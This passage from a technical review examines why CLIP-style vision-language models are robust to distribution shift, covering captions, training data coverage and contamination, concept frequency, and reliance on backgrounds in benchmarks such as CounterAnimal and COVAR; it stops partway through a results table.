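In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue that captions and the contrastive loss both contribute to robustness. Their main example is photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass. Cows vary a lot in appearance, while grass looks much the same everywhere, so grass is easier for a classifier trained on labels to use. A model trained like CLIP has to match each photograph with its own caption rather than with the captions of other cows, so it must use the details that distinguish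 one cow from another.

The calculation uses two features. The animal feature, z_animal, averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with variance σ². The background feature, z_back, is also close to +1 or −1 and hardly varies around those values. It matches the class in a share p of the training images, but in only half of the test images. By an earlier theorem, when p is close to 1, a linear classifier trained on labels has a test accuracy of at most two thirds, and at most one third on images where the background does not match the class.

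With contrastive training, the score for class y is approximately

(1 + σ²) · y · z_animal + (2p − 1) · y · z_back.

If σ is 1 and p is nearly 1, the animal has a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 1. When the background is misleading, the score for the correct class averages 2 − 1 = 1, with a standard deviation of 2, so the model is right Φ(1/2) = 69% of the time. When the background matches, it is right Φ(3/2) = 93% of the time. The average is 81%, while no classifier could exceed 85% on these data.

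The result depends on what the captions include. If they contain only the word "cow", variation among cows adds nothing to the animal's weight, which falls from 2 to 1. The animal and background features then cancel when they point to different classes, and accuracy on the misleading images falls to 50%. In the model, the written class name also contains no information about the background. A real text encoder trained on many captions about cows in meadows may well associate cows with meadows.

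In another version of the argument, the model learns about one class from captions for images of other classes. Most photographs of trees may show green leaves, but the model learns that trees need not be green from a caption that mentions a bare tree behind a wolf. This mechanism requires many classes. If the misleading feature is ten times as strong as the true one, and features of other classes appear at a third of their usual strength, Xue and colleagues' condition for perfect accuracy requires roughly 3,600 classes. That is more than ImageNet's 1,000 but plausible for web captions.

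Their experiments on photographs give more limited support. They used two captioned datasets, MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions, to train a small network on top of pretrained encoders. The caption-trained version had higher effective robustness on the shifted ImageNet sets than the label-trained one, and replacing the captions with labels reduced that robustness. But the caption-trained version was less accurate on the original test set, so the two had similar accuracy on the shifted images.

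Differences in the captions may explain the conflict with Fang and colleagues' results. People wrote the MSCOCO captions to describe the pictures, whereas a Flickr title like "A Phone Call at Night" leaves out most of what is visible. Descriptive captions may well add some robustness, but these studies give no evidence that they add as much as changing the images can.

A change to the training objective might also help. *AspectCLIP* (2026) modifies CLIP's training to account for the many different texts that can describe one image, and reports higher accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. These gains do not necessarily mean higher effective robustness, and the models are small. A linear classifier on AspectCLIP's representations reaches 36.8% on ImageNet, compared with 35.5% for standard CLIP.

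### Rare classes in web data

Web image collections contain far more pictures of some classes than of others. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, studied how much this imbalance harms a model. They call a model robust if its accuracy on a class depends little on how often the class appears in training, which is different from robustness to distribution shift.

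CLIP was less affected by class imbalance than classifiers trained on labels, partly because of its training task. An ordinary classifier compares every picture with all 1,000 classes, so common classes always compete with rare ones. A CLIP batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions includes only about 600 classes. When Wen and colleagues made an ordinary classifier choose from a random subset of classes at each training step, its predictions became about as balanced as those of a CLIP model trained on stock phrases. Subsets of around 100 classes worked best.

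More descriptive captions and more data reduced the bias further, but some of the apparent benefit of language is available without captions. Web images alone did not reduce the bias. Their extreme imbalance made it worse when the dataset was small, while greater variety within each class reduced it.

### Models that learn from web images without text

If images matter much more than captions, models trained without any text should be about as robust as CLIP once they learn from the same pictures. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million web images, with the same architecture and number of passes through the data. They then trained a linear classifier on each model's representations:

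| Model | Pretraining images | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, controlled run | 10 million | 65.8% | 53.0% | 74.7% |
| DINO, controlled run | 10 million | 66.4% | 53.5% | 54.1% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million | 79.5% | 68.9% | 80.8% |
| Original DINO | 1.28 million (ImageNet) | 76.1% | 65.5% | 61.2% |

Captions greatly helped in telling car models apart but did not change the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2. All four models score within about a point of what Recht and colleagues' line predicts for that dataset. ImageNetV2 is a weak test of robustness here, because it also did not separate Nguyen and colleagues' six data sources, and because training a classifier on ImageNet labels removes much of CLIP's effective robustness. Liu and colleagues conclude that the amount of data determines robustness, but their controlled runs did not vary the amount.

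*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) made the same kind of comparison with 2 billion web images and networks of up to 7 billion parameters. Its main test was visual question answering, in which a language model uses the image encoder's output to answer questions about a picture. The text-free models kept improving as they grew, while CLIP levelled off at about 3 billion parameters. From 5 billion parameters upwards, the text-free models did better on average. Making the text-free models larger did not help when they were pretrained on ImageNet, which is smaller and less varied than the web dataset.

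*DINOv3* (2025) reports results on the shifted ImageNet sets for a newer model trained without text. With a linear classifier trained on ImageNet, the model scored 10 points higher than its predecessor, DINOv2, on ImageNet-R, 6 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 points higher on ObjectNet. It roughly matched the best caption-trained models on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and was close behind them on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. High accuracy on these sets therefore does not require training on captions. The models also differ in size and training data, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of captions the way the smaller runs do.

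### A hundred billion pairs

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) extends the number of distinct pairs far beyond CLIP's 400 million. The figures below are for its largest model after training on 100 billion examples, which included repeats when the dataset was smaller. Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from homes around the world, and the task is to identify where a photograph comes from.

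| Distinct pairs | ImageNet, zero-shot | Dollar Street, location |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 70.4% | 35.4% |
| 10 billion | 74.4% | 40.9% |
| 100 billion | 75.1% | 46.3% |

Increasing the dataset from 10 to 100 billion pairs raised accuracy by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 5.4 points on Dollar Street. The first 10 billion pairs probably already include plenty of pictures of ImageNet's classes, while the next 90 billion add pictures of places that were still rare. Neither score measures effective robustness, but the difference shows how a larger dataset can keep adding variety after ImageNet accuracy has almost stopped rising.

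### Choosing images instead of adding them

Developers can also change the training distribution by discarding data. LAION's makers used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each image matched its caption, and kept only pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. In Nguyen and colleagues' linear model, training on data filtered by a more robust model gives a line between those of the unfiltered data and the filtering model, so filtering can pass on some robustness but cannot produce a model more robust than the filter. Whether this explains LAION's robustness depends on how robust a model trained on the unfiltered web data would be, which Nguyen and colleagues had not measured.

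DataComp, a benchmark for data filters, gives every team the same pool of image-text pairs and trains a CLIP model on each team's selection. In the runs reported in *Filter Like You Test* (2025), which used 119 million pairs, the model trained with a filter called NegCLIPLoss scored 33.3% on ImageNet and averaged 27.3% on the shifted ImageNet sets. The model trained with another filter, DFN, scored 36.7% and 30.3%. Both scores were about three points higher with DFN and the gap between them hardly changed, which looks more like the usual rise in shifted accuracy that comes with higher ImageNet accuracy than an additional gain in robustness.

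Part of DFN's lead may come from its fine-tuning on ImageNet. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a rival filter that did better than DFN on 19 datasets but worse on those related to ImageNet, and attributes the worse results to DFN's fine-tuning. A filter that selects pictures resembling ImageNet's can also raise accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet, since they show the same classes.

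On some test sets, large models trained on different data now perform more alike. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four large CLIP models trained on different web datasets, which failed on 6.3% to 9.5% of ImageNet-R images. The paper suggests that a model's ability to handle artistic styles is largely independent of its training data. The comparison cannot establish this, because all four models were trained on huge web collections that probably contain many paintings and cartoons.

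## How much of the test material the training data already covers

If CLIP's training images matter more for its robustness than its captions or loss function, that robustness depends on what the images show. For example, its high scores on sketches and paintings may come mostly from training on similar pictures.

In 2021, OpenAI checked CLIP's training data for copies of test images (sample contamination), but not for other images in the same style (domain contamination). Researchers have since retrained CLIP without the closest matches to the test images, and then without a whole style of images.

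### Removing the closest matches

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* measured how alike two images are by the cosine similarity of the vectors a CLIP model gives them. It matched each picture in ImageNet-Sketch to the most similar image in LAION-400M. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose best match had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a nearly identical match. About 3.1% of the sketches had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had one in the ImageNet training set.

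This correlation alone doesn't show that the matches helped. A common object drawn in a common way will tend to have close matches on the web, and it will also tend to be easy. The researchers therefore deleted the matches and trained new models. Let s(t, x) be the similarity between a test image t and a training image x. For each test image, they calculated

g(t) = the largest s(t, x) among all ImageNet training images x,

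and deleted every LAION image whose similarity to t exceeded g(t). If the best ImageNet match for a sketch of a teapot has a similarity of 0.6, a LAION sketch at 0.7 goes and one at 0.55 stays. Afterwards, no test image has a closer match in LAION than in ImageNet. The researchers started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without its redundant images, and added the ImageNet training set to it.

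| Test set | LAION images deleted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.14 million | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.27 million | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |

Each row is a separate training run. The model in the first row scored 68.3% on ImageNet, and the line for ImageNet-trained networks predicts about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch at that accuracy. The deleted images therefore account for only about 5 of the 36 points by which the original model exceeded that prediction. The researchers concluded that close matches were not the main reason for CLIP's performance.

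Deleting the training images closest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R to 69.4%, about as much as deleting those closest to ImageNet-R itself. This suggests another explanation, that the deleted images had helped with renditions in general and not just with the test images they resembled.

The method left most such pictures in place. It removed a sketch of a dog if the sketch was too similar to one in the test set, but sketches of other animals remained. The researchers said they had not measured CLIP's accuracy on a truly unfamiliar style. Doing so would require a nearly perfect classifier to find every sketch, and they doubted anyone could say exactly what counts as a sketch. A tattoo and a small drawing on a photographed object are borderline cases.

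### Finding the renditions in LAION

A year later, the same five researchers and two others built classifiers to separate photographs from renditions (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They counted an image as a photograph if it preserved fine texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. They put images with elements of both, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, in an ambiguous class.

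One annotator labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M and 12,000 from the test sets. Two others relabelled 3,000 of the LAION images, and the majority vote agreed with the original label on 93% of them. The researchers then trained the classifiers and set their thresholds so that 98% of the validation images accepted as photographs were photographs, and likewise for renditions. Because these thresholds were strict, the classifiers accepted only 41% of the validation photographs and 35% of the renditions.

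| Dataset | Photographs | Renditions | Neither accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 28.4% | 7.9% | 63.7% |
| The same, after the 2023 deletions for all the test sets | 29.6% | 6.4% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet training set | 36.0% | 0.4% | 63.6% |

At least 7.9% of the images in LAION-200M, about 16 million, are therefore renditions. The true share is probably much higher. The annotator classed 26% of the 19,000 random images as renditions, and dividing 7.9% by the 35% detection rate gives about 23%.

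The second row weakens the conclusion of the 2023 experiment. Deleting the closest matches to all the test sets removed only about a quarter of the renditions that the strict classifiers could identify. At least 11 million remained, so the retrained model was still trained on many drawings and paintings.

The rendition test sets also contained photographs. Among 1,000 hand-labelled images from ImageNet-R, 22 were photographs and 119 were ambiguous. Of 1,000 from DomainNet's painting set, 101 were photographs. Such images can raise the score of a model trained only on photographs, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues also made cleaned test sets, keeping only the images that their strict classifiers accepted. This cut ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847.

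### Training on photographs alone

The classifiers yielded two training sets, LAION-Natural with 57 million photographs and LAION-Rendition with 16 million renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained the same CLIP design from scratch on several sets of 57 million images each, and averaged each model's accuracy over five cleaned test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training images | Photograph tests | Rendition tests |
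|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural, with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural, with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Accuracy on renditions was less than half as high without renditions in training. The random sample is an imperfect comparison because it also includes the ambiguous images that LAION-Natural lacks. In the third row, which addresses this problem, swapping in 13 million clear renditions recovered the whole loss and lowered accuracy on photographs by only 0.7 points.

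Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not match the two datasets by object class, so LAION-Rendition may also contain more pictures of the tested classes. This could explain part of the gain from the swap, but probably not most of it, because the model trained only on photographs recognized photographs at least as well as the other models did.

The researchers repeated the comparison with 4, 16, 30 and 45 million images to see whether more photographs would close the gap. At each size, they divided the accuracy of the photograph-trained model by that of a model trained on a random LAION sample. The ratio stayed around 0.4 on most of the cleaned rendition sets and around 1 or slightly higher on the photograph sets.

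A constant ratio means that adding photographs brought the photograph-trained model no closer to one that had also trained on renditions, though both accuracies can rise together. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same with larger datasets, although their largest comparison used only about a seventh as many images as OpenAI's CLIP. If a ratio of 0.4 held for OpenAI's best model, which scored 88.9% on ImageNet-R, a version trained only on photographs would score about 36%, slightly below the 37.7% scored by the ImageNet-trained ResNet-101.

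### The robustness that photographs preserved

Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared their CLIP models with ResNets trained on ImageNet and its subsets. On the new photographs in ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, CLIP trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on LAION-200M. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the LAION-Natural model had much lower effective robustness, closer to that of the ResNets.

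Renditions in the training data therefore explain most of CLIP's robustness to renditions but almost none of its robustness to new photographs. The finding about photographs matters just as much for the critics' predictions, because Yuille and Liu worried more about backgrounds and viewpoints than about drawing styles.

Coverage might still explain the advantage on photographs. LAION-Natural's 57 million web photographs show many more viewpoints and settings than ImageNet's 1.3 million images do. Nobody has removed the photographs with unusual viewpoints, such as those of overturned chairs, and training a classifier to find them all would probably be harder than training one to find drawings.

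The 2023 experiment counts against a simple version of this explanation. By its similarity measure, the closest matches to ObjectNet images were about as close in ImageNet as in LAION-400M, and deleting LAION's closer matches lowered the ObjectNet score by only 0.3 points. But a closest match is a single image, and a network may learn more from a thousand fairly similar photographs than from one very similar photograph. The measure may also depend more on the object in a picture than on the camera angle. It is therefore still unclear how much of CLIP's advantage on ObjectNet comes from training on similar views.

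### Whether the generalization is an illusion

Mayilvahanan and colleagues write in their abstract that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" (OOD means out-of-domain). This is a fair criticism of the common inference that CLIP's high scores on sketches and paintings showed it could handle unfamiliar styles, because most of that performance disappeared when the styles were actually unfamiliar.

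"Merely" is too strong even for renditions. The model trained on photographs scored 17.8%, whereas guessing would score 0.5% or less because each test set has at least 200 classes. Models that started with more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on the rendition tests. The experiments do not support the word "illusion" for new photographs, because CLIP's effective robustness remained after every identified rendition was removed from the training data.

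Kempf and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two experiments. After the 2023 deletions, the model could still learn what dogs look like from photographs and what sketches look like from drawings of other things. It may have combined this knowledge to recognize sketches of dogs. The researchers' controlled runs showed that a CLIP model can do this to some extent, though they note that other factors might explain the 2023 result.

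Doodles were the exception. A model trained on many styles recognized 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles in training, but only 1.7% of doodles from other classes. Removing the word for the style from the captions did not help, so the captions were not the cause. Kempf and colleagues found that the network processed doodles with neurons that overlapped less with those it used for other styles.

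There is also a good case that coverage is a legitimate solution, since someone with sketches to label needs only accurate labels. A web crawl does what Torralba and Efros recommended on a huge scale. The experiment with 13 million renditions shows that covering a known style can greatly improve accuracy on it with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere.

The disagreement is mainly about what can be predicted from the test scores. A high score on ImageNet-Sketch is good evidence that a model will handle other sketches like those on the web, but not that it will handle a style the web lacks. For such a style, the photograph-trained model is a better guide. Users often cannot tell whether the training data covers their images, especially when the developer has not released it. Coverage therefore fixes the shifts that developers anticipate or that a crawl happens to include, but these test sets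 can no longer show how a web-trained model will handle other shifts.

Some later work therefore looks for harder tests. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that evaluations of CLIP should include more challenging data, closer to what the model might encounter in use, and LAION-C is a set of distorted images designed to be unusual even for web-trained models. The first paper also reports that, after fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP did worse on datasets that differed more from ImageNet. This result fits the explanation that CLIP's robustness depends on its pretraining data and that fine-tuning erases some of what it learned, but doesn't establish it, because fine-tuning could also weaken a more general ability.

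### How accuracy depends on the number of examples

The comparisons so far treated a style as either present in the training data or absent from it. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied how accuracy depends on the number of training examples of each concept. Most of their 4,029 concepts were class names from test sets or nouns from captions. They counted each concept's examples in five pretraining datasets, four of which had been used to train the CLIP models they tested. They counted an image-caption pair only if the caption contained the concept's name and an image-tagging program found the concept in the picture.

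Across ten CLIP models and 17 classification datasets, zero-shot accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of this count:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(f),

where f is the number of matching pairs and b is the number of percentage points gained each time f grows tenfold. Accuracy on image retrieval and the quality of the pictures made by 24 image generators followed the same pattern. These are the average classification accuracies for three of the CLIP models:

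| Matching pairs found | Conceptual Captions 12M, base transformer | LAION-400M, base transformer | LAION-400M, large transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 51.8% | 60.4% |
| 1–10 | 25.6% | 52.1% | 58.9% |
| 10–100 | 32.1% | 57.1% | 62.4% |
| 100–1,000 | 45.7% | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 57.1% | 70.7% | 76.7% |

In the middle column, accuracy rises by 18.6 points from the second row to the last. The number of examples increases tenfold three times over those rows, so b, the gain per tenfold increase, is about 6.2 points. Going from 3 examples of a concept to 30 requires 27 new images and adds about six points. Going from 3,000 to 30,000 adds the same amount but requires 27,000 new images, and the next six points require 270,000. Udandarao and colleagues describe this pattern as needing exponentially more data for linear improvements.

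The relation cannot continue indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. On the two smallest datasets, accuracy dipped for the most common concepts. Udandarao and colleagues suggest that many of these concepts have names with several meanings, such as "watch" and "fly", or cover a wide range of things, such as "dog".

Their title also claims more than the first row supports. They say that accuracy is significantly lower for concepts with no matching pairs. This is true for the smaller datasets, but in both LAION-400M columns accuracy differs little between no pairs and 1–10 pairs, and the large model did slightly better with none. A count of zero may mean only that the search missed the relevant images. A picture counted as an example of "1993 Volvo 240 Sedan" only if its caption contained all of those words and the tagging program recognized the car. The researchers left such concepts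 out of their main analysis because the counts were unreliable. The 60.4% could come from missed pictures, knowledge of related concepts, or both.

Rare concepts may also be harder to recognize. Many are bird species or aircraft variants, which a model could confuse even with plenty of examples. Udandarao and colleagues ran two checks on other explanations. First, they retrained CLIP without the 50 million images in LAION-200M that were most similar to the test sets. Accuracy was lower, but it still rose with the logarithm of a concept's count in the training data, so the relation does not depend only on close matches. They then found the same pattern in a model trained on 30 million computer-generated images. Neither check separates rarity from difficulty. To do that, researchers would have to add pictures of selected concepts to the training data and see whether accuracy rose as predicted.

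### Concepts that stay rare on the web

Over two thirds of the concepts in the classification tests were extremely rare in the pretraining data. The same concepts also tended to be rare in each dataset, even though the datasets were collected and filtered differently; concept counts correlated at 0.63 to 0.97 between datasets. A larger crawl would therefore tend to add many pictures of common things and only a few of rare ones.

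Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 images of 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake, the tropical kingbird and eggnog, for a test set called Let It Wag!

| Pretraining data | Model parameters | ImageNet | Let It Wag! | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 428 million | 75.5% | 45.3% | 30.2 |
| LAION-400M | 428 million | 72.7% | 46.6% | 26.2 |
| LAION-2B | 428 million | 75.3% | 51.0% | 24.2 |
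| LAION-2B | 2.54 billion | 80.1% | 63.5% | 16.6 |
| DataComp, filtered with DFN | 986 million | 83.4% | 71.9% | 11.5 |

The second and third rows allow a rough check of the logarithmic relation. In the earlier table, the large LAION-400M model gains 5.9 points for each tenfold increase in concept frequency. LAION-2B is about five times as large as LAION-400M, so if every concept became five times as common, the model should gain 5.9 × log₁₀(5) = 4.1 points. The actual gain on the rare concepts was 4.4 points. Two smaller models gained 5.1 and 8.9 points, so the prediction is only approximate.

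Accuracy can improve without more data. The models in the third and fourth rows used the same dataset, but the one with six times as many parameters was 12.5 points more accurate on the rare concepts and only 4.8 points more accurate on ImageNet. The formula therefore describes how accuracy varies among concepts for a given model, and a better model can be more accurate at every concept frequency. Udandarao and colleagues noted that more capable models were closing the gap between rare-concept and ImageNet accuracy, but still concluded that current models do poorly on rare concepts. All 40 models they tested scored lower on Let It Wag! than on ImageNet.

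### New combinations of familiar objects

If a model needed separate examples of every combination of objects, the logarithmic relation would greatly strengthen Yuille and Liu's counting argument. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models need such examples in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, using two standard collections of captioned photographs. The model had to find the right photograph for a caption, or the reverse, and succeeded if the right answer was among its top ten.

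For each pretraining dataset, the researchers selected the test items whose objects had all appeared in pretraining, but never all in the same image-caption pair. These made up 17% to 44% of the items in photograph searches and 89% to 98% in caption searches. CLIP found photographs about as well for the new combinations as for familiar ones. It was slightly worse at finding captions for them, but still performed well.

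Wiedemer and colleagues could predict its success from how often each object had appeared separately. For a test item with n objects, they took the geometric mean of the counts,

f_avg = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(1/n).

If one object appeared in 100 training pairs and another in a million, the geometric mean is 10,000. Making either object ten times as common would raise the mean to about 32,000, but that would take 900 new pairs for the rare object and nine million for the common one. The researchers therefore recommend balancing how often objects appear instead of just collecting more data.

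These results are evidence against the strongest form of the counting argument, since CLIP did not need to train on each set of objects together. But the test for novelty was lenient, because a photograph with five objects counted as a new combination even if the training data included every group of four of those objects. Many photographs contain several background objects, which helps explain why up to 98% of the items counted as new when the model searched for captions. A model can also often pick the right photograph by recognizing one or two distinctive objects, without understanding how they are arranged.

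Wiedemer and colleagues considered only which objects were present. They expect performance may be harder to predict when a model has to match several attributes to the right objects, as with a red cube beside a blue sphere. Their tests also did not vary camera position, lighting or surface texture, all of which Yuille and Liu include in their count.

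## Reliance on backgrounds and other incidental cues

A familiar animal in an unfamiliar place is one of the simplest new combinations to show a classifier. Yuille and Liu expected models to fail on such pictures because they rely on backgrounds (prediction 3). The background is a useful clue in most pictures, so ordinary training rewards a network for using it.

Suppose a network must tell polar bears from brown bears, and the two are equally common. In the training photographs, nine in ten polar bears stand on snow, but only one in ten brown bears does. Snow then multiplies the odds of a polar bear by nine, and its absence divides them by nine. If the animal's fur and shape favour "polar bear" by 4 to 1, the combined odds are 36 to 1 on snow but 4 to 9 on grass, so the network mistakes a polar bear on grass for a brown bear. If fur and shape favour "polar bear" by 20 to 1, the odds on grass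 are 20 to 9, and the network is still right. The background therefore changes the answer mainly when the evidence from the animal is weak.

Reliance on incidental cues also varies between classes. *Spuriosity Rankings* measured how much accuracy models lost on each class when its usual incidental cues were absent. These losses had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models, so different models tend to lose the most accuracy on the same classes.

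Average accuracy largely hides a model's reliance on backgrounds when unusual backgrounds are rare. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a CLIP model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. If one photograph in 20 showed grass, the model's average accuracy would be 96.3%, only 1.3 points below its accuracy on snow, although its error rate is about twelve times as high on grass.

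### Moving the same bird

The most direct test keeps the object and replaces its surroundings. The Waterbirds dataset combines pictures of water birds and land birds with backgrounds of water and land. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports these accuracies for OpenAI's CLIP:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Water birds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Land birds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

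Changing the background from water to land lowered accuracy on water birds by 18.2 points but raised it on land birds by 8.6, so the background biased predictions towards the kind of bird that usually lives there. A modified model called CLIPpy was less sensitive to the background, although it had trained on only 12 million image-text pairs, far fewer than CLIP.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that CLIP's accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 72.9% with a ResNet-50 and 83.6% with a large vision transformer. Cutting out the bird and placing it on plain grey raised these figures to 92.5% and 96.0%. These higher scores are inflated because they used the correct label to decide which cut-out showed the bird. Without the label, the transformer reached 86.8%.

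*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) describes another test, which adds random noise to the background and leaves the object intact. On photographs of loggerhead turtles, accuracy fell by 74 points for a ResNet-50, 54 for a CLIP vision transformer and 31 for an ordinary vision transformer of the same size. These results cover only one class, and noise also makes a picture unusual in other ways.

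Altering images lets researchers control the background closely, but the results can look unnatural. Photographs of animals in unusual places avoid that problem, but they differ from typical photographs in more than the background. For instance, a flamingo photographed against the sky is probably flying, so its pose is different too.

### CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues built a test set called CounterAnimal from photographs on iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. For each class of animal, they downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs, discarded unclear ones and labelled each background with one of 14 words, such as "snow", "grass" or "water". They ran a CLIP model on the photographs and kept the classes whose accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. Within each class, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the easy group, and those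 with the lowest-accuracy background became the hard group. This left 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

The groups therefore show where one CLIP model did well or badly, not how common each background is. To test whether the model did better on more common backgrounds, Wang and colleagues examined the 100 closest matches to each animal's name in LAION-5B, a larger LAION collection. The easy background was more common than the hard one in 36 of the 44 classes they list, though many of the counts were very small.

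On CounterAnimal, the CLIP model used to choose the photographs scored 67.1% on the easy group and 37.0% on the hard group, a drop of 30.2 points. Other CLIP models dropped by 6.6 to 24.2 points, and 15 ImageNet-trained models dropped by 7.7 to 20.3. Wang and colleagues concluded that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP models to the dataset's incidental cues.

In a second version, the backgrounds were chosen using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The table pairs models with nearly the same accuracy on the easy photographs. Each cell gives the easy score, then the hard score.

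| Model that chose the backgrounds | ImageNet-trained model | CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | VGG-11: 73.4%, 56.1% | ViT-B/16, OpenAI: 73.1%, 56.6% |
| CLIP | ResNet-101: 81.8%, 68.2% | ViT-L/14, LAION-2B: 82.2%, 66.3% |
| CLIP | ViT-B/16: 85.0%, 75.0% | ViT-L/14, OpenAI: 85.4%, 70.3% |
| CLIP | ConvNeXt-L: 89.1%, 81.5% | ViT-L/14, DataComp: 89.3%, 79.9% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | VGG-11: 73.8%, 46.7% | ViT-B/16, OpenAI: 73.5%, 56.6% |
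| ImageNet ResNet-50 | ResNet-101: 82.4%, 59.5% | ViT-L/14, OpenAI: 81.7%, 67.6% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-L: 89.9%, 77.2% | ViT-H/14, DFN: 89.3%, 79.7% |

In these pairs, the ImageNet models scored up to 5 points higher than the CLIP models on the hard photographs when the backgrounds were chosen using CLIP. When they were chosen using the ResNet-50, the CLIP models scored 2 to 10 points higher. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the two families learn different incidental cues. But each version of CounterAnimal selects images by one model's errors, as ImageNet-A does, so neither can show which family relies on backgrounds more overall.

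The selection alone does not explain the drop, though. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lost 15.1 points on the first version and 14.1 on the second, and most other CLIP models had similar drops on both. The clearest exception is the model used to choose the first version's photographs, which lost 30.2 points on that version and 19.7 on the second.

### How much of the drop comes from the background

If the background caused the whole drop, removing it should make the two groups equally easy. Rubinstein and colleagues cut the animals out of the CounterAnimal photographs and placed them on a grey background. For a large CLIP model, the gap between the groups shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, or to 8.8 when they chose the cut-outs without using the correct labels. They concluded that the hard photographs may be 8 to 10 points harder for reasons other than their backgrounds.

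The 6.5-point reduction in the gap is only a rough estimate of the background's effect, because the method also crops and enlarges the animal, which could help most with small or distant ones. In another test with AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the object's outline as an extra input, the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. That is weaker evidence against the background's importance, because AlphaCLIP still receives the whole picture.

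In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) examined individual errors. Their method groups similar patches of an image, blocks the model from using one group at a time, and measures how much the image's match with the predicted class name falls. They counted an error as background-driven if the regions that mattered most lay mainly in the background.

The tested CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones were background-driven. Far more were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Background-driven errors rose from about 2.0% of easy photographs to 3.4% of hard ones, which accounts for only 1.4 of the 14.5 additional percentage points of error.

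This measure probably misses many cases. In the bear example, most of the evidence comes from the animal even when the background changes the prediction, so a map of important regions would highlight the bear. The method also cannot easily detect errors caused by the absence of a helpful background. The background's share of CounterAnimal's drop is therefore uncertain, but these two estimates put it between a tenth and a little under half.

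### Model size and training data

Agarwal and colleagues also built a benchmark, COVAR, that controls the setting more closely. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. A CLIP ViT-B/16 was 23.8 points less accurate on these images than on the originals. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The editing may have distorted some of the objects, so the new settings may not explain the whole drop.

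For six large CLIP models, the two benchmarks give different impressions of progress:

| CLIP model and training data | CounterAnimal drop | COVAR accuracy | Background-driven share of COVAR errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 16.0 points | 59.7% | 16.9% |
| ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 12.6 points | 60.2% | 16.4% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 10.6 points | 61.6% | 17.8% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 15.1 points | 56.5% | 17.1% |
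| ViT-L/14, DFN-2B | 10.2 points | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp | 9.4 points | 62.2% | 15.7% |

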